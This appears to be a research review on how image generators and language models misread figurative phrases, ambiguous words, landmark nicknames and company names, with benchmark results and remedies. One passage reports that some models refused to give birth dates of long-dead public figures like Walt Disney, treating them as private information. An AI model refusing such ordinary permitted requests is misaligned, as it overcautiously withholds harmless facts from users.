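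To save money, the researchers tested a tenth of the collection, 193 prompts with the same mix of languages and types as the full set. Five generators each produced one image per prompt. The researchers instructed them to use the sentence's figurative meaning as guidance, a hint few users would think to give.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then looked at each image and answered four multiple-choice questions. They asked whether the tenor was still the subject, whether the image avoided showing the vehicle as an object, whether the scene made sense, and whether the figurative meaning came across. Each answer earned between 0 and 3 points. Dividing these marks by 3 and weighting them gives the V-Score, which runs from 0 to 100:

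V-Score = 100 × (0.3 × tenor + 0.3 × vehicle + 0.2 × scene + 0.2 × meaning)

Suppose a picture gets full marks on everything else but contains an unmistakable dragon and so gets 0 for the vehicle. Its V-Score is still 70. With 1 point for the vehicle it would be 80. The generators' average scores all fell between these two figures, so they say little about how often the error occurred. The marks for the vehicle are more informative:

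| Generator | Average V-Score | Top mark for keeping the vehicle out (% of images) | One of the two lowest marks (% of images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 79.3 | 35.8 | 53.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 79.1 | 31.6 | 57.0 |
| DALL-E 3 | 78.9 | 35.4 | 57.3 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 78.9 | 33.2 | 61.1 |
| DALL-E 2 | 77.4 | 32.3 | 60.9 |

Across all five generators, only 33.6 per cent of images got the top mark for keeping the vehicle out, and 57.9 per cent got one of the two lowest marks. About a fifth got zero. On each of the other three questions, more than 70 per cent of images got the top mark.

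Idioms were consistently difficult. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because an idiom's words don't reveal its meaning. Comparisons that rest on a visible likeness were easier. A generator can draw an island shaped like a dragon, but nothing about a bucket's shape or colour helps it to depict "kick the bucket" as a death. The evidence on idioms is thin, though, because the sample contained only 30, seven of them in English. Several generators also did worse in Arabic and Japanese.

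### Why ordinary scores miss the error

Many tests of image generators turn the prompt into a list of questions and check the picture against it. For the dragon prompt, one question might be whether the picture contains a dragon. A picture that mistakenly shows an actual dragon passes, and a picture that only gives the island a dragon's outline may fail.

Ma and colleagues ran a test of this kind, modelled on the established TIFA method, on 200 images generated from 40 of their prompts. GPT-5.5 wrote five questions for each prompt without being told which words were the tenor and which were the vehicle. The generators' average scores ranged from 92.0 to 98.5 out of 100. GPT-Image-2 ranked first on this test but fourth on V-Score, while Grok Imagine ranked last on this test but first on V-Score. Across individual images, the two scores were practically uncorrelated (−0.042).

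That figure somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. On the TIFA-like test, 168 of the 200 images got full marks, and a score that barely varies can't correlate strongly with anything. But the lack of variation also makes the test of little use for comparing generators on figurative prompts.

*Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion without using a language model as judge. The detector YOLO recognises 80 kinds of object, including benches, knives and giraffes. Language models wrote similes that compared other things to these objects, such as "The tree branch looks like a baseball bat". Other language models filtered the similes, leaving 1,576. If YOLO found a baseball bat in the picture of the branch, that counted as an error.

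Three people also rated 500 of the images. YOLO's detections correlated strongly (0.83) with their judgements of whether the vehicle was visible. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches a text, and PickScore, which predicts which pictures people will prefer, are both widely used automatic scores. They had almost no correlation with the raters' judgements of how well a picture reflected the whole sentence (−0.04 and −0.03). CLIPScore also tended to be higher when the vehicle was easier to see.

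The raters tended to give an image lower marks for reflecting the sentence when the vehicle was more visible, with a correlation of −0.60. This supports the assumption in VISTA's scoring that people reading such a sentence don't want to see the vehicle.

### Labelling the tenor and vehicle before drawing

If a language model can tell which word is the vehicle, it can warn the image generator. Ma and colleagues built a tool called VISTA-Guard that does this without any retraining of the generator:

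1. A language model reads the prompt and decides whether it contains a figurative comparison that could cause the error.
2. If it does, the model identifies the tenor and the vehicle.
3. The model writes extra instructions to keep the tenor as the main subject, leave the vehicle out as an object, and suggest its qualities through such things as shape, colour, lighting or posture.
4. The generator receives these instructions along with the original prompt.

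In one example, an Arabic sentence compares a sunset to wine. Without the tool, the generator drew a reddish sky with a glass in the foreground. With it, the generator drew a crimson sky and no glass, and the V-Score rose from 80 to 100. In another example, a Chinese sentence compares snow on trees to pear blossom. The generator drew flowers on the branches without the tool and only snow with it.

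VISTA-Guard raised the average V-Score by 7.9 points, from 78.7 to 86.6. The gain ranged from 5.2 points for Grok Imagine to 9.9 for GPT-Image-2. The researchers also tried a generic warning against adding unrelated objects or taking figurative language too literally. It raised the V-Score by only 1.3 points and left the mark for the vehicle almost unchanged, apparently because it didn't specify which object to leave out.

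However, the pictures seem to have become slightly worse in other ways. The average mark for keeping the vehicle out rose by 1.08, from about 1.6 to about 2.6 out of 3. Given its weight in the formula, this alone should have added 10.8 points to the V-Score (1.08 ÷ 3 × 0.3 × 100). The total rose by only 7.9, so changes in the marks for tenor, scene and meaning must together have lowered it by about 2.9 points. The same calculation gives a loss for each of the five generators. Perhaps some pictures became less expressive once the vehicle was removed.

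VISTA-Guard also gives the generator nearly the same criteria the judge applies, so some gain was to be expected. Asking people which of two pictures they preferred, without telling them the criteria, would be a stricter test.

Explaining an idiom to the generator doesn't always work either. *When Meaning Isn't Literal* (Das, Guha and colleagues, 2026) describes producing pictures for a collection of 3,533 Hindi, Bengali and Thai idioms. GPT-4o turned explanations of the idioms into prompts for DALL-E 3. One Hindi idiom literally refers to nine, two and eleven but means to run away. Some of its pictures showed the sum 9 + 2 = 11, so the annotators discarded them, rewrote the prompts and tried again.

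A cruder remedy is to keep redrawing the picture. Wang and colleagues allowed up to five new attempts from the same prompt, changing only the random starting point, and stopped once YOLO no longer detected the vehicle. For Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, this cut the share of pictures containing the vehicle from 61.4 to 24.4 per cent. But a picture without the vehicle can still be a poor one, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, an ordinary branch that looks nothing like a baseball bat would pass their test.

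### When the vehicle belongs in the picture

Ma and colleagues kept only prompts in which the vehicle did not need to appear. VISTA can therefore detect when a system draws a vehicle it should have left out, but not when it leaves out an object it should have drawn. A system that removed every vehicle it could find would do very well on the test, even if it also removed the bucket from a picture of a farmer kicking one in his milking shed.

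VISTA-Guard's instructions exclude literal prompts and prompts where the user wants both things in the picture. VISTA contains no such prompts, so the study can't show whether the language model recognises them. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since language models tend to read literal uses of idioms figuratively. A tool that relies on a language model to decide which objects to remove could bring that tendency into image generation.

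Some users want the literal image even when the phrase is figurative. Someone designing a greeting card about nerves may want actual butterflies in a stomach, because the joke depends on seeing both meanings at once. *Visual Puns from Idioms* (Xiao, Yang et al., 2025) presents a system that makes such pictures for 1,000 English idioms. A language model describes a scene that combines the two meanings, Qwen-Image draws it, and a third model tries to identify the idiom from the picture. If the answer is wrong, the system revises the description and tries again, up to a limit of five pictures.

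When the prompt was only the idiom, GPT-5 guessed correctly for 52.3 per cent of the pictures. This rose to 67.6 per cent when the prompt was a description written by Anthropic's Claude, and to 79.8 per cent after up to four revisions. The figures depend heavily on which model guesses. A small Mistral model guessed correctly for only 29.4 per cent with the same method.

Showing an idiom's literal image probably makes the idiom easier to guess, so the same picture could score well in one study and poorly in the other. Visible butterflies would help a picture in the test by Xiao and colleagues but lower its V-Score. The test result is the relevant one for the greeting card, while the V-Score is probably more relevant for an illustration in a novel. A prompt that contains only the words "butterflies in my stomach" doesn't indicate which of these the user is working on.

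### Whether newer generators do better

DALL-E 2, from 2022, and GPT-Image-2, from 2026, did almost equally well at keeping the vehicle out, with average V-Scores of 77.4 and 78.9. With only one image per prompt, a difference of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

The simplest explanation is that four years of progress have improved qualities V-Score doesn't measure, such as how attractive or detailed a picture is. A crude picture and a superb one can get the same score if both contain the dragon. Developers have also worked hard to make generators include everything a prompt mentions, which may make this error more likely.

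The results for similes fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues tested five open models and found the vehicle in the following shares of their pictures:

- Dreamlike: 29.8 per cent
- Stable Diffusion 3.5: 32.5 per cent
- FLUX: 34.9 per cent
- PixArt: 49.5 per cent
- Qwen-Image: 61.4 per cent

Dreamlike, from 2023, made the error least often, and Qwen-Image, from 2025, made it most often. Qwen-Image did worse even though it processes the prompt with a large language model, which might be expected to handle similes better than Dreamlike's CLIP, an older kind of model that learned to match pictures with captions. The five models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the language model caused the errors.

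To see where the vehicle came from, the researchers made a picture from each layer of the component that processes the prompt. In Dreamlike, the vehicle often appeared in the middle layers, but it was gone from the final picture for 522 similes and stayed for 469. In Qwen-Image, it typically first appeared about two thirds of the way through the layers, then stayed for 967 similes and disappeared for 323. Dreamlike therefore seems to have dropped many vehicles that it had begun to represent as objects.

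Another possible explanation for DALL-E 2's score is that VISTA doesn't distinguish well between generators. On the TIFA-like test, DALL-E 2 tied with DALL-E 3 and beat Nano Banana Pro. It also gained more from VISTA-Guard's detailed instructions than DALL-E 3 did, although OpenAI designed DALL-E 3 to follow detailed descriptions more reliably. These results are surprising for a 2022 model, especially as about half the prompts were in Japanese or Arabic.

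*T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) did find clear differences between generators. Its 800 prompts include 200 idioms in everyday sentences, such as one about a man who opens a meeting with a joke to break the ice. Across all the prompts, proprietary generators such as GPT-Image-1 did much better than open ones. The scoring measures whether a picture conveys the intended meaning, so a generator might score well even if it also draws literal ice. In VISTA, though, even the marks for meaning were close. DALL-E 2 got the top mark on 82 per cent of images and GPT-Image-2 on 86 per cent.

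Two small checks support using GPT-5.5 as the judge. Twelve people scored 30 images, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.94 with GPT-5.5's. A second model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, scored the 200 images from the smaller test slightly lower than GPT-5.5 did and ranked the generators in almost the same order. GPT-5.5 therefore seems able to tell good images from bad ones, which makes the high rate of vehicle intrusion fairly credible. Establishing that generators haven't improved since 2022 would take more images per prompt and more human raters.

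### Matching pictures to idioms

*SemEval-2025 Task 1* (Pickard, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2025) describes AdMIRe, a competition in which systems rank finished pictures by how well they fit the meaning of a phrase in a sentence. Each item has a sentence containing a phrase such as "bad apple" and five pictures. Two pictures show the figurative meaning, one strongly and one mildly. Two do the same for the literal meaning, and the fifth is unrelated. Unlike VISTA, AdMIRe includes sentences that use the phrase literally, so a system can't succeed by always choosing the same kind of meaning.

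The task isn't easy for people. Twelve fluent speakers of English put the expected picture first 71 per cent of the time on average, and the best of them did so 86 per cent of the time. The best system, which used language models with carefully chosen prompts and combined several answers, scored 83 per cent on the same items.

The second competition covered 15 languages, but English was not a test language, and the results were worse. The winning system put the right picture first 60 per cent of the time (Arslan, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026, *MWE-2026 Shared Task*). It scored 67 per cent on literal uses and 55 per cent on idiomatic ones. Most of the other systems also did better on literal uses.

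*ITUNLP at MWE-2026 AdMIRe 2* (Site, Arslan and Eryiğit, 2026) describes the winning system, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first classifies the phrase in a sentence as literal or idiomatic and then ranks the pictures by how well they show that meaning. If Gemini refuses to answer, the system uses GPT-5.1. With only captions instead of pictures, the system's score fell to 56 per cent. The pictures helped more with literal uses than with idiomatic ones. Results by language ranged from 86 per cent in Brazilian Portuguese to 27 per cent in Ecuadorian Spanish.

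A simpler experiment shows how strong the literal default can be. *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding* (Torunoğlu-Selamet, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA-CLIP-18B, a large CLIP-type model, with only the phrase and the five pictures. In English, the model ranked the strongly literal picture first 90 per cent of the time and the strongly idiomatic one 6 per cent. Gemini's preference for the figurative meaning was about as strong when Almheiri and colleagues tested it on text without context. The two experiments used different phrases and languages, but the models' defaults were clearly opposite. In Ecuadorian Spanish, however, EVA-CLIP favoured the idiomatic picture, ranking it first 38 per cent of the time and the literal one 23 per cent.

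Pickard and colleagues think captions are the likely cause of the literal default. Models that connect words with pictures learn from captioned images, and people probably use few idioms in captions. People may well caption a photo of a rotten apple "a bad apple", but few would caption a photo of a troublesome colleague that way. A language model learns from a much wider range of text, in which the figurative use may be far more common.

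If this is right, image generators should default to the figurative meaning of phrases that people use figuratively in captions. The researchers suggest asking one for a "hen party", since people often photograph the pre-wedding celebration of that name. They also ran into the opposite error with "one-armed bandit", an idiom for a slot machine. They couldn't find a prompt that made Midjourney draw an actual bandit with one arm.

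Several teams tried to correct for these defaults. One replaced idioms with plain equivalents before matching them to pictures, so that "dirty money" became "illegal money". *PolyFrame at MWE-2026 AdMIRe 2* (2026) used the same idea in the second competition, but got only 16 per cent of idiomatic uses right, against 57 per cent of literal ones. A plain equivalent removes the misleading words, but the model still has to recognise a picture of the idiom's meaning.

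The best team in the first competition instead tried to reduce the language model's tendency to read phrases figuratively. Before showing the model the sentence, they asked it to write examples that used the phrase literally. This raised its accuracy at telling literal from idiomatic uses from 91.4 to 98.6 per cent. Adding the same step before VISTA-Guard decides whether a prompt is figurative might stop it from removing the farmer's bucket.

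## Words and landmark names with two meanings in image generators

Image generators sometimes draw both meanings of an ambiguous word in one picture. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) gave OpenAI's DALL-E 2 the prompt "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium", and 11 of 12 pictures showed both the animal and a baseball bat. A person could take "bat" to mean either one, but wouldn't take it to mean both at once.

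The study generated 12 pictures for each of 17 prompts of this kind, and about 80 per cent showed both senses. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke the error, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary users encountered it. When used alone, most of the words produced a single sense, and only "bass" and "date" produced both. "Fan" by itself gave the cooling device, but "A fan at a hot sports event" gave a cooling device and a sports fan in all 12 pictures, because the surrounding words suit both senses.

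More specific wording usually prevented the error. A prompt for a "fruit bat" over the stadium produced only the animal. Avoiding the ambiguous word didn't always work. When the prompt asked for a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site, DALL-E 2 drew both kinds of crane, the bird and the machine, although the word "crane" wasn't in the prompt. It didn't do this when the prompt was just "a bird and a construction site". Rassin and colleagues infer that the generator converts the text into concepts before drawing them.

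### Why a generator can draw both senses

A component called a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, or vectors. Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, using the vectors as a guide. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, argue that the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a sum of its senses:

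v(bat) ≈ a × v(animal) + b × v(baseball bat)

Here a and b stand for how strongly each sense is present. A program that translates "bat" into French may start from a similar blend, but it has to output either "chauve-souris" (the animal) or "batte" (the sports equipment), which selects one sense. A diffusion model uses the whole blend at every step and never has to select one, so both senses can end up in the picture.

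White and Cotterell tested the two halves of this explanation on Stable Diffusion because they could not inspect DALL-E 2. To see whether a generator can draw two things from one blended vector, they averaged the vectors of two prompts, such as "dog" and "lake", and made 30 pictures from each average. Both things appeared in 41.5 per cent of the pictures, only one in 55.2 per cent and neither in 3.3 per cent. The researchers used only pairs that they had already seen produce both things, so the figures show that a blend can work but not how often blends work in general. Averaging "cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal instead, perhaps because similar concepts have similar vectors.

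The other half of the explanation is that the encoder blends the senses of an ambiguous word. White and Cotterell wrote matching prompts, such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker", and compared the vectors for "bat". They used the differences to estimate a direction for each sense. They could then remove one sense from the vector to steer the picture towards the other. For example, they could edit the vector for "bass" in "a man holding a bass" to favour the fish.

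### When surrounding words favour the wrong sense

Context should help a generator choose the right meaning, as the seed catalogue did in the calculation about the Bean. But a generator can give too much weight to a single nearby word. Google's 2022 generator Parti had trouble with a prompt about an astronomer marrying a star. Marriage implies a film star, but "astronomer" suggests one in the sky, and Parti drew a star in the sky even when the prompt said "movie star".

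Google's researchers then replaced the astronomer with a politician. Parti drew a man and a woman, but added a five-pointed star. A much longer prompt, which put the astronomer in a tuxedo and the film star in a white dress, produced some wedding couples with the cosmos behind them. The researchers think the cause is the huge number of astronomical and five-pointed stars in the training pictures. In the terms used earlier, the prior for those senses of "star" was too strong for the longer prompt to overcome fully.

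Names showed the same pattern. A prompt for a football flying over "a Lincoln" produced a statue of Abraham Lincoln, and the researchers had to add "car" or "SUV" to get the vehicle.

Parti builds a picture from a sequence of small pieces, predicting each from the earlier ones, much as a language model writes text. Because it isn't a diffusion model, White and Cotterell's explanation doesn't directly cover it. Parti chooses its pieces one at a time, but apparently nothing forces them all to reflect the same sense of "star".

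### How often both senses appear

The largest count comes from *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), which studied homonyms, words with the same spelling but unrelated meanings. Two language models proposed 330 words, and linguists cut the list to 171 whose senses are common, distinct and easy to draw. They dropped "orange", for instance, because the fruit is also that colour. Eleven open diffusion models then each drew every word 50 times, for a total of 94,050 pictures.

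More than 1,400 people judged the pictures and labelled about 95 per cent of them as not showing two senses of a word. They couldn't agree on roughly one picture in ten. Playground 2.5 drew two senses most often and CogView 4 least often, but CogView 4 often drew none of the word's meanings, which is hardly better. Larger models did no better or worse than smaller ones.

The prompts in that study were single words, but people usually write at least a phrase. *Visualizing Ambiguity* (Elsharif, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2025) used short sentences for its V-LAB data set. Ten of the prompts contain a word with two senses, such as "A crane next to the house" and "Glasses on the table". Ten people chose the more natural reading of each prompt. DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL then drew each prompt ten times, and the researchers judged which reading each picture showed and compared the results with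 the people's choices.

| Reading in the picture | DALL-E 3 (%) | Stable Diffusion XL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The one most people chose | 53 | 41 |
| The other one | 20 | 38 |
| Both | 27 | 21 |

The people disagreed about some prompts. All ten took "a key on the desk" to be a metal key, but only six took the crane to be a machine. On average, 83 per cent of them chose the majority reading. Among the pictures that showed a single sense, DALL-E 3 matched the majority 73 per cent of the time. Stable Diffusion did so 52 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. For about half of the prompts, repeated attempts with either generator gave different readings.

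On V-LAB's idioms and metaphors, by contrast, neither generator ever drew only the literal reading of phrases such as "the city that never sleeps". DALL-E 3 mixed the literal and figurative readings in 56 per cent of pictures and Stable Diffusion in 27 per cent. This looks better than the record of drawn vehicles in VISTA, but several of V-LAB's ten phrases are easy to illustrate, such as "a blanket of stars", which is just a starry sky.

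The three estimates of how often both senses of a word appear in an image differ mainly because the studies used different prompts. Rassin and colleagues wrote context that suited both senses and got about 80 per cent. Kaskov and colleagues gave no context and got about 5 per cent. Elsharif and colleagues got 20 to 30 per cent, but used only ten sentences. None of the studies covers newer generators such as GPT-Image-2 or Nano Banana Pro.

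### Separating the senses by rewriting the prompt

Kaskov and colleagues also used a language model, Qwen3, to expand each word into a full description for the generator. A full description of a bat needs details, perhaps a cave at dusk or a batter's grip, and each detail makes one sense more likely. The language model therefore chooses between the senses, which the generator can avoid doing when it is given only the word.

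The experiment tested prompt rewriting on one generator, PixArt Alpha. By the human labels, the share of pictures showing both senses fell from 5.54 to 5.03 per cent, a difference of about 44 pictures in 8,550 that could easily be chance. By an automatic judge's labels, the share fell much more, from 9.58 to 5.66 per cent, but those labels agreed only loosely with the human ones. The experiment also couldn't show whether the rewriting chose the right sense, because a prompt of just "bat" doesn't indicate which one the user wants.

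A second experiment, with Russian prompts, did test whether the images showed the right sense. Many generators work best in English, so a common approach is to translate prompts from other languages first. This can make a clear word ambiguous. The Russian word *svidanie* means a social meeting, but its translation, "date", can also mean a fruit or a day on the calendar. The researchers took 37 senses of 17 English homonyms, translated the Russian words for those senses into English, and had Playground 2.5 generate images from the translations.

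Half of the pictures showed the wrong sense. This is roughly what one would expect, since translation had turned Russian words for different things into the same English word, and the generator had no information about which one the user had typed. When Qwen3 expanded the prompt in Russian before translation, the share of pictures with the wrong sense fell to 22 per cent, and the share with both senses fell from 16.5 to 8.9 per cent. The expansion helped because the language model still had the unambiguous Russian word, which it would not have if an English speaker typed only "date".

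### Landmarks named after ordinary objects

In *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, some single words produced images of something with a famous name instead of an ordinary object. "Stitch" frequently produced the cartoon character Stitch, and "bat" often produced Batman, even though the prompt didn't name him. Landmarks could cause the same problem because many have names or nicknames made of everyday words.

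Image generators can make two kinds of error with landmark names that are also ordinary words. A generator may draw a legume when the user wants the Bean sculpture in Chicago. It may also draw the Flatiron Building in New York when someone writing about the history of laundry asks for a flatiron, an old type of clothes iron. As with idioms, correcting one error can cause the other.

A generator might also combine the two meanings, as Stable Diffusion did with the cat and the dog. *Cloud Gate* is nicknamed "the Bean" because of its shape, so a giant mirrored kidney bean might look right to someone who has never been to Chicago.

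If captions determine what generators draw by default, as Pickard and colleagues suggest, generators should handle famous nicknames better than idioms, because visitors do caption their photos of the sculpture "the Bean". Less famous landmarks would not have this advantage. *TextTIGER* (Ozaki, Jinnno and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Giant's Castle, a mountain in South Africa. A generator without this information may well draw a castle.

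Their remedy is to look up the name on Wikipedia, have a language model summarise the entry and add the summary to the prompt. They tested it on 2,764 captions of landmark photos, using the same five open generators as the simile test by Wang and colleagues. One of their measures, DINOScore, compares the generated picture with the real photo. Summaries by GPT-5 raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's DINOScore from 36.5 to 53.2 and Qwen-Image's from 40.4 to 54.4. When the researchers added the whole Wikipedia introduction instead of a summary, Qwen-Image's score fell to 20.2.

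A description can supply knowledge that the generator lacks. But the data set already links each caption to the right Wikipedia page, so the system never has to work out what the name refers to. Without that link, a system given "the Bean" would have to choose between the articles on the sculpture and the vegetable. If it chose the wrong one, the extra detail would make the wrong picture more convincing.

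### Landmarks that appear by default

A generator can also add a landmark that the prompt doesn't mention. In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) gave several OpenAI generators the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" 30 times each and identified the landmark in the foreground. St. Stephen's Cathedral was the foreground landmark in 29 of GPT Image 1's pictures, 22 of DALL-E 3's, 18 of GPT Image 1.5's and 14 of DALL-E 2's.

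DALL-E 2's lower figure only partly reflects variety. Ten of its pictures had no identifiable Vienna landmark, and five of those showed buildings from other cities, including Milan Cathedral. GPT Image 1.5 always drew something from Vienna and varied its subjects more than GPT Image 1 did, with four pictures of Schönbrunn Palace and five of the church Karlskirche.

The cathedral is a sensible default for someone who just wants a picture of Vienna, but it is less helpful for someone who wants an ordinary residential street. The name is also ambiguous, since there is a Vienna in Virginia, but none of the landmarks Liu and colleagues identified is there. The study covers only one city and one prompt, so it can't show whether a few extra words would change the default.

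Part of the default may come from prompt rewriting, which happens before the generator starts drawing. DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts automatically, and so does GPT-4o when it passes a request to GPT Image 1. GPT-4o's rewritten prompts mentioned the cathedral before any other landmark in 18 of 30 cases, and the cathedral was the main landmark in 21 of the resulting pictures. Rewriting can therefore add a landmark that the user never mentioned, just as it can narrow "bat" to one sense.

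### Names the generator doesn't know

A nickname made of ordinary words can at least be read literally, but an invented name may have no literal meaning. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) found that the generator Midjourney often responds to unknown terms with one of a few stock pictures, such as a woman with a bird on her head. The researchers tried 130 short prompts, including made-up names, misspellings, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog, and found that unrelated prompts gave nearly the same picture.

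The researchers looked for this in real use by collecting 757,728 Midjourney pictures made from prompts of at most 25 characters. They grouped pictures that looked alike and discarded groups whose prompts had similar words or meanings. Just under 5 per cent of the pictures remained. Longer prompts probably have a lower rate, because words that Midjourney recognises tend to override the ones it doesn't. If a user asks for a wedding in front of a monument with an obscure nickname, Midjourney might draw a wedding somewhere else.

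Users don't always notice when an image generator fails to recognise a word. Simonen and colleagues showed 48 people a prompt for a woman with a raven on her head, along with a picture generated after "raven" was replaced with the nonsense word "Greagoft". Average satisfaction was 4.9 out of 7, slightly higher than the 4.6 for a picture generated from the prompt shown with it. An obvious default image scored only 2.4. The researchers suggest that generators could point out words they don't recognise, or ask about them.

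A warning about unknown terms wouldn't appear when an image generator misreads "Bean" and draws the wrong thing. In early trials by Simonen and colleagues, words with several senses rarely triggered default images, presumably because Midjourney does recognise such words.

### A test for landmark nicknames

We found no systematic test of landmark nicknames on current image generators. The closest studies do not test this. *TextTIGER* supplies the right referent, and *When Cultures Meet* (2025), which tests pictures of people at landmarks in five countries, lists landmarks by established names such as Cologne Cathedral and the Taj Mahal.

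A useful test could take about 100 landmarks named after ordinary things, from the Bean to places known mainly to locals. Each name would need several prompts:

- one that clearly means the landmark, such as "tourists taking photos of themselves in the Bean in Chicago"
- one that clearly means the object, such as "the bean left on the plate after dinner"
- one without context, such as "a picture of the Bean", in both capitals and lower case
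- one with an unambiguous name for each, such as "*Cloud Gate*" and "a kidney bean"

The unambiguous prompts would show whether the generator can draw the two things at all. If it draws a legume for the tourist prompt but draws the sculpture correctly when the prompt says *Cloud Gate*, the nickname caused the error. If it fails on both, it may not have learned what the sculpture looks like, and a description like those used in *TextTIGER* could help.

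Each generator would draw every prompt perhaps ten times, and people who hadn't seen the prompt would say whether the picture showed the landmark, the object, both or neither. The researchers should also keep any rewritten prompts, so that they can tell whether the language model or the generator made the mistake. They would then calculate two error rates:

Missed landmarks = pictures showing only the object ÷ all pictures for prompts that mean the landmark

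Unwanted landmarks = pictures showing only the landmark ÷ all pictures for prompts that mean the object

Reporting the rates separately would reveal a generator that always drew the sculpture. Pictures showing both things would need their own count. The prompts without context would show each generator's default reading, which the researchers could compare with what people say they expect.

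## Names shared by a company and something else

Many companies are named after animals, fruit, gods, places or their founders. When a user asks about Jaguar, Apple or Boeing, a chatbot has to work out whether they mean the company or its namesake. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested 49 such names on six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The study's design is still useful because it tests separately whether a model knows that a name has two meanings and whether it uses the right one.

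### Testing one name in four ways

Each name in the study refers to a company and also to an animal, a fruit, a mythical figure, a person, a place or an abstract idea. The researchers first asked each model to describe the two meanings separately, such as Jaguar the company and the jaguar as an animal. They kept only names for which all six models could describe both, so every model in the later tests knew both meanings.

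Models could describe both meanings of a name and still answer that it had only one. When asked whether a name could mean anything other than the animal, fruit or person, Llama 3 answered yes for every name, but GPT-3.5 did so for only about a third.

To find each model's preferred reading, the researchers listed Jaguar with Puma, Penguin, Greyhound, Dove, Fox and Lynx and asked what the names had in common. All the models treated these names as animals, but treated a list of founders' names, such as Ford, Disney and Boeing, as companies. A list that includes Penguin and Fox already suggests animals, so this test doesn't purely measure a default reading.

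The next request was "Provide the founding year for Jaguar". It doesn't mention a company, but a species of cat has no founding year, so only the company makes sense. All six models answered about the company. The clue outweighs even a strong expectation that "Jaguar" means the animal. The researchers checked only which meaning each answer used, not whether the year was right.

"Provide the speed for Jaguar" was meant to imply the animal in the same way, but none of the six models interpreted it that way. All six did when the request said "an animal Jaguar". Their reading of the first request was somewhat reasonable, since Jaguar's cars also have a top speed.

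Finally, the researchers took facts from a model's own answers and asked the same model whether they were true.

### Knowing both readings but using the wrong one

The models used the right reading 85.3 per cent of the time overall, ranging from 77.6 per cent for Google's small Gemma model to 91.9 per cent for GPT-4o. When the request only implied the reading, the average was 80 per cent. It was 85.4 per cent if the implied reading was the one the model preferred and 74.5 per cent if it wasn't.

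The table breaks down the results for requests that only implied the reading.

| Type of name | Right reading when asked for the company's founding year (%) | Right reading when asked about the other meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (speed) | 100 | 64 |
| Fruit (colour) | 100 | 81 |
| Mythical figures (gender) | 71 | 63 |
| People (date of birth) | 100 | 62 |
| Places (area) | 100 | 58 |
| Abstract ideas (level of abstractness) | 93 | 78 |

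Across all 49 names, this averages about 94 per cent for the company and 67 per cent for the other meaning. That gap is much larger than the one between preferred and other readings. The questions probably account for part of it, because hardly anything except an organisation has a founding year, but a company's products can have a speed or a colour. When asked for the colour of Apple, Llama 3 first suggested silver or space grey, which is a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question.

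The models failed more clearly with "Boeing", as all six took "Provide the date of birth for Boeing" to be about the company. Llama 3 gave the company's founding date and, in the same sentence, named William E. Boeing as a founder. When asked for William E. Boeing's date of birth, it gave one immediately. It could therefore supply the date and connect the man to the company, but it still treated the surname alone as the company's name.

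Saying "a person Boeing" helped only a little. Two of the six models then understood the request correctly, and one of those declined to give the date because it was personal information. Mixtral replied that Boeing was a corporation, not a person. All six models understood the short Disney request to be about Walt Disney, but only three did when it specified a person. Models often refused these longer requests, apparently treating them as attempts to get private information, so the results for people reflect caution about privacy as well as misreadings.

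The same gap between knowing a fact and using it appears in questions without ambiguous names. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. The lengths a model gave usually implied the right answer more often than its direct choice did. The direct choices leaned towards the more famous river and, more strongly, towards the river in a particular position in the question. The largest models relied more on the figures they knew, and all the models did so more when they wrote out their reasoning first.

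### Checking an answer by asking again

The models did not reliably confirm their own answers. Llama 3 did best, fully confirming more than 80 per cent of its answers. GPT-3.5 confirmed none of the birth dates it had given. When asked whether Disney was born on 5 December 1901, it answered no and then gave the same date as the correct one.

Sedova and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but it doesn't show that the model had lost track of whom the name referred to. GPT-3.5 wrote "no" before it produced the date. In the main test, the instructions also told the models to say no if they couldn't answer. Asking the original question again in full and comparing the two answers would probably be more reliable.

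### Where default readings come from

As with idioms, a model may default to one reading of a name because it saw that reading more often in training. Sedova and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, so they used Wikipedia page views as a substitute. The page views fit several of their results. Boeing's page had about 16 times as many views as its founder's, while Walt Disney's had more than his company's. They don't fit the result for Jaguar. The animal's page had about 12 million views and the company's 8 million, yet no model gave the animal's speed.

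In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used two OLMo models, whose training data is public, so they could count mentions directly. They searched all 7.4 trillion tokens for mentions of people, places, organisations, works of art and products. For each of these five types, they kept the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned entities from a larger sample, for a total of 2,000.

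They then asked the models which of two entities was more popular, and turned the answers into a score s for each entity using the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A is judged more popular than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

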